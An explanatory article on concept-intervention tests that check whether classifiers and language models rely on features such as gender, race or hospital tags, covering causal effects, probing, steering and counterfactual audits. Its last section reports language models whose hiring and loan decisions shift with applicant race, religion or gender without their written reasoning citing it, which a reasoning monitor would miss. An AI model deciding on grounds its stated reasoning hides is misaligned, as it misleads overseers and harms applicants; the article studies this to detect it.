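# Testing Whether a Model Relies on Undesirable Features by Intervening on Concepts

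## What the test asks

A machine-learning model can reach correct answers for reasons that its users would reject. A model that reads chest X-rays may respond to a tag that one hospital prints on its films, and a model that screens loan files may respond to the applicant's race. Accuracy on past cases may not reveal the fault, because the tag would have predicted disease if that hospital treated the sickest patients. A concept intervention tests for such faults. The tester picks one concept, meaning a property of the input that people can name and recognise, such as gender, a hospital tag or the colour of a bird's wing. The tester then changes that concept while trying to hold everything else fixed, and measures whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the model relies on the concept. This reliance is a defect if the concept is an undesirable feature, meaning one that should not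 affect the decision under the law or in the judgment of domain experts or the model's users.

### Three questions about one classifier

*Grad-CAM* (2016) reports an experiment in which researchers further trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures that a search engine returned for each profession. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but got 82% right on the test set. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to its output highlighted faces and hairstyles, and its errors included labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results were skewed in the same way, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. The researchers then added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of pictures per class the same.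 The retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test set, and in the published examples its heat maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes.

A network relies on gender if its decision depends on gender, so that the same photograph would get a different label if the person in it were of the other gender and the coat, the pose and the room stayed the same. Gender does correlate with the label in the data, which anyone can confirm by counting photographs, without a model, but this correlation does not establish reliance. Showing that the network represents gender, in the sense that someone could recover it from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, does not establish reliance either.

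The heat maps make it plausible that the network relied on gender, but a face also shows age, expression and glasses. The retraining is better evidence that the skewed pictures caused the problem. But it produced a second network, so we cannot use it to measure how much gender affected the first network's output for a particular photograph.

*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) audits vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. For each healthcare role, the audit ranked a set of face images by the model's score for the role's name, then examined the gender and ethnicity of the people in the top places. If one group dominates those places, the model's scores correlate with gender or ethnicity. But the faces belong to different people, who also differ in many other ways, so the ranking alone cannot show which difference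 affected the scores.

### Observing a concept and setting it

The difference between a classifier's average "doctor" score on photographs of men and its average on photographs of women does not isolate the effect of the concept "male". *CausaLM* (2020), a paper on explaining text classifiers, explains that concepts are correlated, so the two groups differ in more than the one concept, a problem statisticians call confounding. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a dataset in which cars and bicycles appear together, at a correlation of 0.8. A good enough bicycle classifier may ignore the cars entirely, so that editing them out hardly changes its output, yet many explanation methods would still identify "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle". The same problem applies to the concept "male" and the class "doctor".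 For that case, Goyal and colleagues describe the ideal intervention as replacing every male doctor in the pictures with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, then checking how the classifier's output changes.

No calculation on the same photographs can solve the problem without further assumptions. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains that we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, though cleaning them does not change the risk.

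Pearl's notation distinguishes the two situations. E[Y | X=x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X=x)] is the average of Y if someone set X to x in every case. Formally, one writes an equation for how each variable gets its value, then replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the others unchanged. Whatever used to determine X (smoking, in the case of the fingers) no longer affects it.

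Goyal and colleagues carry this over to classifiers. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, and let C be a concept that is present (1) or absent (0). The causal concept effect is

E[f(x) | do(C=1)] − E[f(x) | do(C=0)]

The formula gives the average output if every input had the concept, minus the average output if none did, with everything else about the inputs unchanged. Without the two do's, it becomes the shortcut above, which Goyal and colleagues use as a baseline.

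A made-up example shows how much the two quantities can differ. It has 100 doctors and 100 nurses, with men and women in the same proportions as in the search results. Every doctor wears a white coat and no nurse does. Classifier A gives a "doctor" score of 0.9 to anyone in a coat and 0.1 to anyone else. Classifier B gives 0.7 with a coat and 0.1 without one, and adds 0.2 if the person is a man.

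| Photographs | Number | A, as taken | A, gender switched | B, as taken | B, gender switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 78 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Female doctors | 22 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Male nurses | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Female nurses | 93 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Gender and profession correlate at 0.72 in this set. Classifier A averages 0.83 for the 85 men and 0.25 for the 115 women, a gap of 0.58. Intervening to make all 200 people men would give A an average of 0.5, because half of them wear coats, and making them all women would give the same average. The causal effect of gender on A is therefore zero, and the whole gap comes from the coats. Classifier B does use gender, with a causal effect of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but its observed gap is 0.64, only slightly larger than A's, so it would be hard to tell from the gaps alone which classifier uses gender.

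Trained networks behave like this too. Goyal and colleagues generated pictures of a single bar, horizontal or vertical, and trained a network to report the orientation. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Because they generated the pictures, they could recolour a bar without changing anything else. The network gave the same answer for either colour, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that works from the network's internal numbers, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0. With a 99-to-1 split, the network did use colour, and the causal effect rose to 0.58, while the same difference computed without the do-operators was 1.00. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the feature.

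### The effect on a single input

An average can hide things. If a change of gender raised the score by 0.2 for half the photographs and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, the average effect would be zero while every score depended on gender. So testers also want the effect for one input at a time. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect of changing C from c to c′ as

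E[f(x) | do(C=c′, U=u)] − f(x_u)

Here u stands for the circumstances that produced the original input x_u. For a restaurant review, u might be one diner's evening at the restaurant. In practice, the tester takes a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept being tested, and subtracts the model's output for one from its output for the other. The mean of these differences over many pairs estimates the average effect.

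Medical researchers cannot directly measure a drug's effect on an individual patient, because a patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B in the same week. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that a model is easier to study because one can run it on the same text under both conditions and compare the results. Making the second input is still hard. Goyal and colleagues assume that a tester can change one concept and leave the others alone, and they note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another.

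Testers also have to decide what "everything else" covers. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds test texts such as CVs from an explicit graph of which concepts influence which. Changing a concept also changes the concepts that depend on it, and a language model then writes the new text. If such a graph made work experience depend on race, switching the race would also change the experience, and the measured effect would include both changes. That combined effect is sensible to measure, but strictly speaking, reliance on race is the effect of switching the race while keeping the experience the same.

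### Layers, activations and directions

The discussion so far treats the model as a black box. Studying what it represents, or intervening inside it, requires some knowledge of its structure. A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation, and each entry in the list is the value of one neuron.

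A single neuron usually does not stand for a concept such as gender or white coats. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying networks, explains that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that a concept is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for concept directions. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, each activation is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a concept direction is a line through that space along which the concept's presence varies.

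One simple way to find such a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations average (4, 3) for photographs of men and (1, −1) for photographs of women. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. A new photograph with activation (2, 1) has position (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2 along this direction. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used this method to find a direction for a user's expertise. They averaged a language model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over sentences typical of a beginner.

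If a direction in a layer tracks a concept, the layer carries information about that concept, but later layers may not use that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose the answer. Then they trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the tense of new sentences from the trained network's activations. In one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to about 61% when the vectors started out random. These networks were small by present standards, but one clear case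 is enough to show that a network can represent a concept without using it.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the behaviour changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which studies how networks respond to further training, treats this distinction between readable and used properties as established.

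### The parts of a test

For any model, the tester has to name a concept and have a way to change it. For the doctor classifier, the concept is the gender of the person in the photograph. The tester could change it by using an image generator to redraw the person, or by altering the network's activations.

The next step is to choose an outcome measure, which can change the result. Switching gender shifts every score from classifier B above by 0.2, but it flips none of B's 200 decisions if B answers "doctor" whenever the score passes 0.5. On these photographs, B therefore passes if the test measures decisions but fails if it measures scores. Scores give the better warning, because a woman with a half-hidden coat who scored 0.4 would have scored 0.6 as a man and been classified as a doctor.

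Testers compare the model's output on the edited picture with its output on the original. Because any edit disturbs a picture somewhat, they also add a placebo control, an alteration of similar size that leaves the concept unchanged.

Last, somebody has to judge whether reliance on this concept is acceptable in this task, because the same shift in the model's output can be appropriate for one concept and biased for another. This judgment can't be made by measurement alone. Fuentes and Mueller explicitly allow profession, education and whether the user is an adult or a child to count in assessing a user's competence, and they rule out gender, race and socioeconomic status.

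### Changing the input or changing the internals

An intervention on the input asks what the whole model does with a concept. One on the internals asks what the later layers do with a representation of it. Vig and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio was 13.1. The proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, is the total effect of the edit. (A preference for "he" after "the man" is just good English. The size of the number reflects how far "nurse" had tilted the model towards "she".)

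A total effect doesn't show where in the network the change happened. To find out, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence but set a single neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". The resulting change in the output is the indirect effect through that neuron.

The two kinds of test can disagree. Toker and colleagues changed the input and found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, barely responded to demographic concepts. Fuentes and Mueller compared outputs with internals in three smaller open models. The reading level of the models' answers changed little with the user's stated race or gender, but the activations did shift along the expertise direction, for instance between White and Hispanic users in one model. The evidence for this shift is thin, because a caption in the same paper reports no significant differences by gender or race. Their evidence from steering, which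 means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, is stronger. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise in a hiring task reduced the share of applicants it accepted from 95.3% to 41.2%.

So the later layers of that model do act on the expertise direction. This does not show that an applicant's race ever moves the activations that far, which can only be tested by changing the application itself. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mortgage decisions, where steering showed that racial information inside the model could affect the decision even though the title describes the outputs as fair. Conversely, a model may change its decision when the applicant's race changes but not when a tester alters one particular direction, because the information reaches the decision by another route.

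## Choosing the concepts and deciding which are undesirable

A tester cannot tell from measurement alone whether a model's reliance on a concept is wrong, and so needs a standard to judge it by. This need is easy to overlook because researchers often call an unwelcome feature "spurious", as if that were a fact about the data. The word does have a fixed meaning in statistics, where a correlation between two variables is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third variable causes both.

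Machine-learning researchers seldom use it that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found only 12 that appealed to causation. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation would not hold in new data, in 104 that the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it could do harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (Some papers made more than one complaint.)

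For a hospital tag in an X-ray, all four complaints apply. In other cases, only some do. If race correlates with repayment in a lender's files, it probably will next year too, so a loan model that uses race may still predict well on new data. The objection is that it harms people. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night, which could predict the tides fairly well even though the moon causes both. Because a model can meet one standard and fail another, a tester should write down the standard before running the test.

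### One attribute, several tasks

Uterine fibroids are more common among Black patients, so a planner estimating how many cases a clinic will see has good reason to consider race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, gave a different task to two small versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. Each model read a summary of one patient's hospital stay and had to decide from it whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. For this task, they want the model to reason from the patient's own history, and they consider it a fault if the model appeals to how common the condition is in a group.

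They made two copies of each summary, one describing the patient as African-American and one as white. They compared the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For fibroids, the preference was 0.51 higher on average when the patient was Black, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 1.7. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is also more common among Black patients, the difference was 0.18.

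Knowing how common fibroids are among patients of the same race could help a model estimate a patient's probability of having them. This is a much weaker reason to use race when the task is to find evidence in the notes, because the patient's race is not a clinical finding about her uterus.

Ahsan and Wallace also used a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain medication, so race has no legitimate role in the decision. The larger model was biased against medicating Black patients and the smaller one was biased in favour of it, and both biases count as faults.

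For some tasks, a model should depend on a concept such as gender, but only to a limited degree. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, cite a study in which GPT-4 described typical patients. It made 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients female, while the true share is about 66%. A model that ignored gender would also get this share wrong.

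### Equal outcomes and proxies

Forbidding a model to use an attribute is different from requiring equal outcomes across groups. The usual form of the second requirement is demographic parity, under which the model must give a positive answer equally often in each group. Suppose a model flags patients for fibroids based only on whether their notes mention heavy bleeding, and the notes of 30 of 100 Black patients and 15 of 100 white patients mention it. Switching the race in the notes changes no decision, so the model does not rely on race. It still violates demographic parity because it flags 30% of Black patients and 15% of white patients. Its developers could restore parity by having it ignore the symptom in half of the Black patients who have it, but then it would rely on race.

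Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity as a goal for the related reason that enforcing it can make a model disregard clinical features that correlate with race. A concept intervention tests whether a model uses the attribute, so an auditor whose rules require equal outcomes has to measure outcomes instead.

A model can also use an attribute that the text never mentions. Ahsan and colleagues point out that language models can infer a patient's race from clinical notes even when the notes no longer mention it. In the hospital records that Ahsan and Wallace studied, only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. Yet a single feature inside the larger Gemma model separated the notes of Black and white patients with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC is the chance that a random note from one group scores higher than a random note from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

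A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about an undesirable one. Suppose a hiring model doesn't use an applicant's stated race but gives lower scores to graduates of a college whose students are mostly Black. A test that changes only the stated race will miss this, because the college stays the same. To detect it, the tester has to list the college as a separate concept.

Judging a proxy is harder than judging the attribute behind it, because a proxy may also matter in its own right. High blood pressure in pregnancy is somewhat predictive of race, but no doctor would want a model to ignore it. A partial check is to test whether the proxy predicts the outcome within one group. If an applicant's college does not predict job performance among applicants of the same race, it is hard to see a legitimate reason for the model to use it. The same problem arises inside the model,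 where race and clinical concepts may share features. Ahsan and Wallace observe that a tester would then have to work out whether an apparently clinical feature is actually a proxy for race.

### Lists written by experts

The most direct way to choose concepts is to have experts name them before anyone looks at the model. Dermatologists have a checklist for melanoma, the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) turned this rule into concepts such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil" to audit a network that classifies pictures of skin lesions. They took a second list, of things that should not matter, from earlier reports. It included hairs, plasters, rulers and reddish skin. Neurons that matched reddish skin and blue plasters contributed strongly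 to the answer "not melanoma".

If experts list the undesirable concepts before the test, it is harder for them to excuse an awkward result afterwards. But the list covers only the concepts they thought of, and tests do miss others.

Dreyer and colleagues' method, SemanticLens, reduces this problem by comparing the lists with every important neuron in a layer, so that neurons matching nothing stand out. Their main example is the "ox" class of ResNet50v2, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

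1. They described each neuron by its favourite images. They took the 30 images that activated it most, cropped them to the relevant part, and passed them to CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture lands near its caption. The average of the 30 vectors stood for the neuron.
2. They wrote two lists. The valid concepts included curved horns, hooves and a wide muzzle. The spurious ones included grassland, cart, palm tree, Indian person and copyright watermark.
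3. They compared every neuron with every concept on both lists.
4. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer "ox" by tracing the score backwards through the network, and dropped neurons whose contribution never reached 2.8%.
5. They tested the suspicious concepts on generated images.

The comparison in the third step uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For a neuron with vector θ, the valid alignment is

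a_valid = max over v of [cos(v, θ) − cos(e, θ)]

where v runs over the vectors of the valid concepts and e is the vector of an empty text. The spurious alignment is the same formula with the other list. If both values are zero or less, no listed concept fits the neuron better than an empty text does, and a person should look at its images. Inspection of this kind, after an earlier round of labelling, had turned up neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Some of ImageNet's ox pictures show farmers ploughing, which explains the people.

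The audit found neurons for horns and rough fur, as hoped, but also important neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. In the final step, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures of these spurious concepts without an ox, then compared the network's "ox" scores for them with its scores for real ox photographs. When each picture contained one spurious concept, the AUC stayed above 0.98, so the scores easily separated the two sets. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.

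The concepts raise the score when they occur together, but the test doesn't measure by how much. It compares palm trees with oxen, and a network could rely heavily on palm trees and still score real oxen higher. Measuring the causal concept effect requires the same scene with and without the palm tree. The top-five result is also partly due to the available classes, since ImageNet, as Bell and Wang note, has no class for "person".

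The neuron labels are imperfect too. Dreyer and colleagues tested their labelling method by generating pictures of each label and measuring how strongly the neuron responded, where 0 is its weakest response to any label and 1 is its strongest. For ResNet50v2, the labels averaged between 0.45 and 0.75, depending on the vocabulary, while random labels averaged 0.13 or less. A neuron labelled "palm tree" therefore probably has something to do with palm trees, but another label might fit it better.

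Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 26 other classes and found none in which all the important neurons matched valid concepts. The network used a neuron for Black people to recognise steel drums, and one for snow to recognise shovels. Most people would object to the use of race, but the use of snow is less clear, because the valid concepts for "red fox" include "running through snow". Similarly, those for "pier" include "open water view", although water is on the spurious list for "ox". Each choice may be defensible, but a different author would have drawn up different lists and found a different number of faults.

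### Candidates found automatically

Researchers can also have a program search the model for suspicious features, and then judge those features afterwards. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, do this for vision transformers, a common type of image model. They train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation with only a few features active at a time. They then use the second network's weights to derive a concept circuit, a graph showing how strongly each feature feeds into features in later layers.

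One way to choose the concepts is to start with the feature that most influences a class's score, then look for earlier features that feed strongly into it but are rarely active on pictures of that class. The rationale is that a model should not rely on something that seldom appears with the object. This search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both results agree with earlier findings by human labellers, though they cover only two classes.

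Chen and colleagues tested whether the connection strengths are meaningful by replacing the ten most strongly connected features of a class with their average values. The accuracy of CLIP's image model fell from 0.60 to 0.22 over 50 classes, whereas replacing random features did not lower it. This supports the circuits in general but doesn't show that the model relies on graffiti. There is also reason to expect false alarms, since Chen and colleagues warn that large weights can appear between features that are hardly ever active together and don't really influence each other. They correct for this by scaling each weight by how often the two features are active together, but this also shrinks the weights of the rare pairs that the search is meant to find.

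The larger difficulty is that a feature's rarity doesn't determine whether it is undesirable. Most of the doctors in the search results that trained the doctor classifier were men, so a feature for maleness would be active on most pictures of doctors. If the model also relied on it, Chen and colleagues' scheme would class it as "causal", their term for features that are both common and influential. A hospital tag that appears on most of the pneumonia films would get the same label, while a rare but decisive symptom would look spurious. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three datasets to reduce such bias, but this helps only if the datasets do not share it.

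### Who rates the candidates

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, automate the judgment as well. They start from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words, find a direction for each word with CLIP, and erase concepts from a model's activations to see which ones matter. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the model's answer the same when all others are gone. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the answer. ("Smallest" means that no concept in the set is superfluous.)

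Suppose a model answers "ship" whenever it detects either a harbour or a boat. Then {harbour} and {boat} are both abductive explanations, and the only contrastive explanation is {harbour, boat}. Erasing either concept alone does not change the answer, so a tester who tried one concept at a time would conclude that the model relied on neither.

A set of 150 concepts has 2^150 subsets, which is too many to check, so Canizales and colleagues limit the search. They also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer, which lets them check a candidate set with a single run.

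They then asked Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to rate each word as relevant or irrelevant to the class. By these ratings, the models used mostly relevant concepts, though a sizeable share of explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. But the prompt defined a concept as relevant if its presence "provides useful information about the class", and gave "wet" as a relevant concept for "ship", while the same paper uses water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious concept.

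The prompt's definition of relevance includes shortcuts, because every shortcut provides useful information about the class in the training data, which is why the model learned it. By that definition, a hospital tag is relevant to pneumonia and maleness is relevant to "doctor". A rater that follows it will catch absurd concepts, such as "sausage" in an explanation for "ship", but approve the plausible correlations that an audit is meant to find. A better prompt would describe the task and have the rater judge whether the decision should change if only this concept changed. Even then, people who know the law or the medicine should make that judgment for a loan or a diagnosis, whereas Canizales and colleagues' prompt casts Gemini as an expert in computer vision.

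The rater also sees only a word, which may not describe what the model responds to. Canizales and colleagues suspect that one network's many implausible concepts come from an inaccurate translation between its activations and CLIP's. That cannot explain the sausage, which came from CLIP itself. When they had an image editor remove concepts such as the sea and the freight from pictures of ships, 96% of the edited pictures kept their original label, and the removed concepts were still present in the activations. They conclude that the model infers the sea from its surroundings. Alternatively, the direction named "sea" may partly track ships, in which case a rater judging the word "sea" would not be judging what the direction actually represents.

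A person therefore has to look at the images to interpret the features, as Chen and colleagues concede about their own. This work can be manageable. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes by showing a machine-learning researcher ten candidate features per class, each with example images and heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours overall. The researcher marked 337 features as spurious, and a second person reviewed them and kept 322.

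Neuhaus and colleagues accept that people use context too, so they call one of these features harmful only if it makes a model predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. Bird feeders, fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, met this criterion because four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". In the human check, however, the second person reviewed only the features that the first had marked, so nobody rechecked those the first had passed over.

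## Changing the concept in the input

A tester who cannot see inside a model can still edit its input. Social scientists first used this method on people. To test employers for discrimination, they send out made-up job applications that signal race only through the applicant's name, then count the replies. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found a 50% gap in callbacks between résumés with white-sounding and Black-sounding names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) compares this result with its own findings on language models.

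An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so these studies compare averages over many employers. A tester can run a model on each version separately and compare its two answers for every applicant. Suppose a model is given 100 résumés, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. It accepts only the woman's version of eight résumés and only the man's version of five. These 13 pairs are discordant, so the flip rate is 13%. The effect on the acceptance rate is 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points in favour of women. This is smaller than the flip rate because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

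### Swapping names and words

The easiest edit replaces a few words and leaves the rest unchanged. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in several ways, such as changing "He" to "She" or "Neil" to "Neila", or adding a marker, as in "male Director". Neila is a rare name and few résumés say "male Director", so a model could be reacting to the unusual wording rather than to gender. In Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions, the advantage for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points depending on the version of the edit. A first name can also suggest age, class or religion, so a tester should use many names for each group.

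Word swaps fail when the rest of the text depends on the swapped word. For example, changing "she" to "he" in a pregnant patient's notes makes the notes inconsistent. Word swaps also fail when a concept isn't tied to particular words, such as whether a diner enjoyed the food, and somebody has to rewrite the text instead.

### Edits written by people

Abraham and colleagues paid people to edit concepts in restaurant reviews for their benchmark, CEBaB. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and chose four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept can be positive, negative or, if the review gives no indication, unknown. Workers were asked to change one concept in a review, such as making the food negative, and leave everything else unchanged. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude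 waiter". The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts, including the originals.

Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and the ratings of the two versions usually differed by at most one star. This variation is acceptable when averaging over many pairs, but it makes any single pair unreliable, since many of the effects are also about one star.

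The label check also misses some faults. One published pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", counts as a change of ambiance from negative to unknown. But the edit reversed the verdict on the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five. On average, the same change of ambiance adds only 0.91 stars.

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test BERT, an early language model they had trained to predict the star rating. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, which suggests that BERT gave service more weight than human readers did.

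Abraham and colleagues also used the pairs to test other explanation methods, which estimate how the model would respond to a change of concept without seeing the edited text. CEBaB contains the edited text, so they could compare each estimate with the model's actual response. As a baseline, they used the model's output on a different real review with the desired values of all four concepts.

Few methods beat this baseline. For BERT, its average error, the distance between the estimated and actual changes in the five rating probabilities, was 0.81. The error was 0.82 for TCAV, 0.86 for CausaLM and 0.94 for random guessing. ConceptSHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among concepts, did worse than guessing, with an error of 1.25. A simple regression that predicts the model's output from the four concept values had the lowest error, 0.74. TCAV, CausaLM and ConceptSHAP were at some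 disadvantage because, unlike the baseline and the regression, they did not use the concept's new value. Still, a tester who can edit the concept in the input has little reason to estimate the edit's effect another way.

### Edits written by language models

Hiring people to edit texts for every new concept is slow, so many recent studies use a language model instead. This requires a way to catch bad edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reuses the CEBaB pairs and adds biographies of surgeons and nurses in which a language model switched the person's gender. It uses only the pairs that two other language models accept.

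*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a longer procedure, in which the editor may mark an edit as infeasible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite using only the input text, the rewrite and the target value. If the rewrite fails, the larger Claude Opus tries once to correct it, and Sonnet judges it again. The researchers discard any rewrite that still fails.

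Discarding bad edits can change what the test measures. Changing the gender is easy in a résumé that shows it only in a name and a pronoun, but much harder in one that mentions a women's college, a women's football team and maternity leave. If the judge rejects most edits to the second kind of résumé, the result mainly describes applicants whose résumés barely show their gender, and a model might rely on gender more for the others.

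Edits can also test concepts unrelated to people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses them to check claims about why a language model behaves as it does. Each claim comes with a prediction that a specific edit to the prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, and the researchers compare the prediction with the measured result. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range.

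### Searching for reasons that a model does not give

Researchers in these studies mostly start with a concept or an explanation to test. Arcuschin and colleagues also automate the search for concepts. They look for ones that change a model's decision but that the model does not cite in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A person who monitored only that reasoning would miss such a bias.

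Their program sorts the inputs for a task into 10 groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs, without access to the tested model's answers, and lists concepts that might sway a biased human judge. For each concept, o3 writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening or reversing it. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to write a positive and a negative version of each input. GPT-5.2 then checks samples of the pairs for unwanted differences. This check removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

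The program next runs the model under test on the original inputs and drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers. It tests the remaining concepts on their paired versions, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number at each stage. When the model's two decisions on a pair differ, GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning and judges whether the model cited the concept; merely repeating a fact from the application does not count. The program also drops concepts cited in more than 30% of these pairs. GPT-5-mini matched human judgments on 84% of 100 samples, and most of its errors were claims that a model had cited a concept when it had not.

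Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B); OpenAI's GPT-4.1; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4; xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast; and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The models decided which job applicants to interview (1,336 inputs), which loans to approve (2,500) and which students to admit to a university (1,500). The résumés came from an earlier study, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. The table gives the largest effect for each main concept.

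| Task | Change that raised acceptance | Largest effect (percentage points) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female instead of male | 5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Hiring | Signs that the applicant is Black | 5.1 | QwQ-32B |
| Hiring | Knowledge of Spanish | 4.0 | QwQ-32B |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Loans | Fluent instead of faulty English | 4.8 | Gemma 3 27B |
| Loans | Formal instead of casual tone | 4.4 | Gemma 3 27B |
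| Loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Loans | Female instead of male | 2.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Admissions | Female instead of male | 6.0 | QwQ-32B |
| Admissions | Name that does not sound white | 5.8 | Gemma 3 12B |

Across all tasks, the program reported 52 effects, averaging 3.4 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, whereas the employers in the 2004 study favoured white-sounding names. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as smaller than that study's 50% gap, but the 50% is a relative difference. If employers called back 6% of one group and 9% of another, the relative difference would be 50% and the absolute difference 3 percentage points.

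In the example about religion, two loan applications differ only in one sentence, which gives the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application because it considered the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, but approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

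One such pair proves little, because the models could give different answers to the same prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer per version, so some pairs would disagree even if their texts were identical. The evidence for reliance is that flips in favour of minority religions outnumbered flips the other way by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions.

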